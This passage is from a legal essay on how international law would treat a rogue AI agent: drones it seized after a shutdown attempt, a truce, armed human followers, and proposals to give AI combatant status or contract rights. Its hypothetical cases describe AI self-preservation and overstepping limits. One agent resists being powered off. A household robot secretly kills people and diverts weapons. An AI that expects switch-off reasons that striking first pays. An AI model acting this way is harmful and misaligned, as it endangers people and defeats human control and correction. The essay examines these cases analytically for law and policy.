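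The government would then have to respond under its domestic law and human rights law. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, says human rights law protects people from state actions involving AI in peacetime, and humanitarian law does so during armed conflict. The government could shoot down the drones under either, since nobody is aboard. The choice matters most to bystanders. If twelve technicians were trapped in the agent's data centre during an armed conflict, an army could bomb the building if it were a military target and the expected civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage. Police have no such permission. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

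Classifying case B as an armed conflict would therefore bring fewer benefits than it might seem. In an ordinary armed conflict, the main effect of the classification is that soldiers may attack members of the enemy group, but in case B there are no members to attack. The classification would only loosen the limit on killing bystanders.

The truce, which is the best evidence that the agent is a belligerent in Clausewitz's sense, has no legal standing either. The agent is the property of the company that made it, so the engineer who cut the power a month later broke no promise that a court would enforce.

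#### If the agent crosses a border

The result changes if the agent's computers are in one state and its drones attack another. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known they were in its waters and had given no warning. By analogy, a government that knows a dangerous agent is operating on its territory and does nothing would probably be responsible for that failure.

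If the victim state bombed the data centre without the host state's consent, it would claim self-defence, although states disagree about whether that right covers attacks by anyone other than a state. In the Red Cross's view, the bombing would probably also start an international armed conflict between the two governments, to which the agent would not be a party.

### The agent with human followers

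If the agent's armed followers in case C have officers, a supply of weapons and some discipline, they are almost certainly an organised armed group, and prolonged fighting with the army would be an armed conflict. Because they hold a provincial capital, the stricter rules of Additional Protocol II might also apply if the state has ratified it.

The followers' motives do not matter in law, although they made it hard to identify the belligerent in Clausewitz's terms. The followers would be an armed group whether they believed in the agent, wanted its money or did not know it existed.

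In law, the agent would be something like the group's headquarters equipment, not a member of the group, and the army could attack the computers running it as military objects. The International Criminal Court tries only people, so if the agent ordered the killing of prisoners, prosecutors could charge the officers who passed on the order and the followers who carried it out, but not the agent.

A version without officers would be much harder to classify. Each follower would receive instructions by phone directly from the agent and know none of the others. In a 2008 judgment, the Yugoslav tribunal held that a group's leadership must at least be able to exercise some control over its members, so that they can follow the basic rules. An agent that can stop its followers' pay has some control over them. Judges might accept that as enough, because the followers are people and the law can bind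 them. They might instead decide that several thousand strangers with the same employer are not a group. Existing case law does not settle the question.

### Pirates, insurgents and mines

Governments have dealt with violent non-state opponents before, and each earlier solution helps with a different part of the problem.

Cicero wrote that a pirate was not a lawful enemy but the common enemy of all, and that nobody had to keep a promise made to one. This is close to the agent's position in case B, where the truce binds nobody. Under the modern law of the sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try its crew. A similar rule for escaped agents would let any government act against one without waiting for the state it came from. But piracy is a crime that people commit for private ends, and a court cannot try software.

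If a warship's crew mutinies, takes control and attacks other ships, the law of piracy also treats the attacks as if a private ship had made them. A state's own weapon can therefore stop being the state's in law. But the rule depends on people having taken control, so it does not automatically extend to a program that does so.

Insurgents could once gain legal rights if a government recognised them as belligerents. Britain in effect recognised the Confederacy in this way when it declared itself neutral in the American Civil War in May 1861. Confederate warships could then stop and search neutral merchant ships, although Britain never recognised the Confederacy as a state. Because recognition was a choice, a government could in theory have extended it to an unusual enemy. Since 1949 the factual test has largely replaced recognition. According to Radin and Coats, many states that drafted the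 Geneva Conventions feared seeming to give rebels legitimacy, so the article on internal conflicts states that applying it does not change the parties' legal status. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant to seem to recognise a machine.

Case A is most like a minefield that outlasts a war. A 1996 protocol on mines makes each party responsible for all the mines it has used and requires it to clear them without delay once active hostilities end, even if the people who laid them no longer want anyone to die. The Red Cross's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting also points out that a delay between setting a weapon and the harm it does does not break the chain of causation in law. Mines do not choose new routes or look for ways around a radio failure, so the comparison is weaker for drones that have learned a goal of their own. A minefield is still a better model than piracy,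 because the army that launched the drones is known and can pay.

### Proposals to widen the categories

Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, begin with the danger that civilian robots could pose to soldiers. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Civilian property cannot count as taking part, and soldiers who are unsure whether property is civilian must presume that it is. So a civilian robot that joins the fighting might be safer from attack than a person who did the same.

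One proposal is a "but for" test of whether a robot behaves like a human being, apart from visibly not being one. If it does, soldiers would judge it by the rules for civilians who fight. A nursing robot that attacks approaching soldiers to protect its patient would pass the test, while a driverless lorry carrying ammunition would fail.

Their last scenario resembles an early stage of case C. A household robot overhears its owners wishing they could help the rebels in a civil war. Without telling its owners, it manipulates driverless cars to kill people and reroutes weapons shipments to the rebels. On the Red Cross's interpretation, soldiers could attack it only while it was carrying out each act, and they might never identify the right moment. Grimal and Pollard would let them attack it at any time after it had taken part more than twice, unless it showed it had stopped.

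The gap is real but narrow. A robot shooting at soldiers is usually a lawful target already, because its use makes it a military objective, and soldiers may defend themselves. The test would not make the agent in case B a party to a conflict, since it concerns only whom soldiers may attack. It also covers only robots, not software in a data centre.

Grimal and Pollard suggest that robots with combatant status should perhaps become prisoners of war when captured. The enemy might then have to return them after the war, and could not lawfully take them apart to copy them. Grimal and Pollard see a possible benefit in slowing the spread of the technology, but armies would be unlikely to accept a rule that stopped them from studying enemy weapons.

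#### Contracts instead of combatant status

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to change the law that applies before any fighting. Under current law an AI is property, so its owner may switch it off or reprogram it whenever its goals turn out to be wrong. A capable agent that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike before it does. Legal penalties do little to deter an agent that already expects to be switched off.

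This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. They do not think a contract not to destroy each other would work, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They rely instead on many small trades, such as computing power in return for a new medicine. If trade over the years were worth another 4 to each side in the example, lasting peace would be worth 7, and attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 5. Each side would then do best to stay peaceful if it expected the other to, but it would still do best to attack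 if it expected an attack. Each side therefore still needs a reason to expect peace from the other, and Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help to provide one.

They would not grant AI every right. A right to improve itself could suddenly shift the balance of power, a right to copy itself could produce an enormous population, and a right to privacy would make its strength harder to judge. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would work on its own, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

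Under this proposal, the agent in case B might have bought its electricity and sued when the engineer cut it off, instead of seizing drones. Like an electricity company, it would still not be a belligerent. The proposal fails, as its proponents admit, if people eventually have nothing to sell that an AI wants. It also offers little protection against an agent that cannot achieve its aims through trade.

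### Whether recognition would let people escape blame

The usual objection to giving AI legal status is that states and firms would use it to shift responsibility. Antunes notes that governments have increasingly relied on irregular forces, including private military companies, to avoid responsibility, and thinks "autonomous" machines could serve the same purpose. In international law, the more independent a group is, the harder it is to hold a state responsible for its actions. Firms could similarly avoid liability at home by transferring a dangerous system to an AI-owned company that had no money to pay victims.

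The objection does not apply equally to every kind of status. If drones were combatants, their state would still be responsible for them, as it is for its soldiers. Giving an AI private rights need not excuse the company that owns it either, because a legislature could make both liable, as an employer and an employee can both be liable for the same accident. Antunes himself ends by calling for AI to be explicitly recognized as a new actor, with rules that attribute its conduct to people.

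A government could most easily evade responsibility if an agent could count as an independent party to a conflict. If its drones attacked a neighbour, it could then claim that they had mutinied and that it was no more responsible for them than for a warship stolen by its crew. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this, since the government would hold the software and the records. A court should be slow to accept the comparison, because mutineers are people whom a state can catch and try. If an agent went rogue, the neighbour could hold only the government that had armed it responsible.
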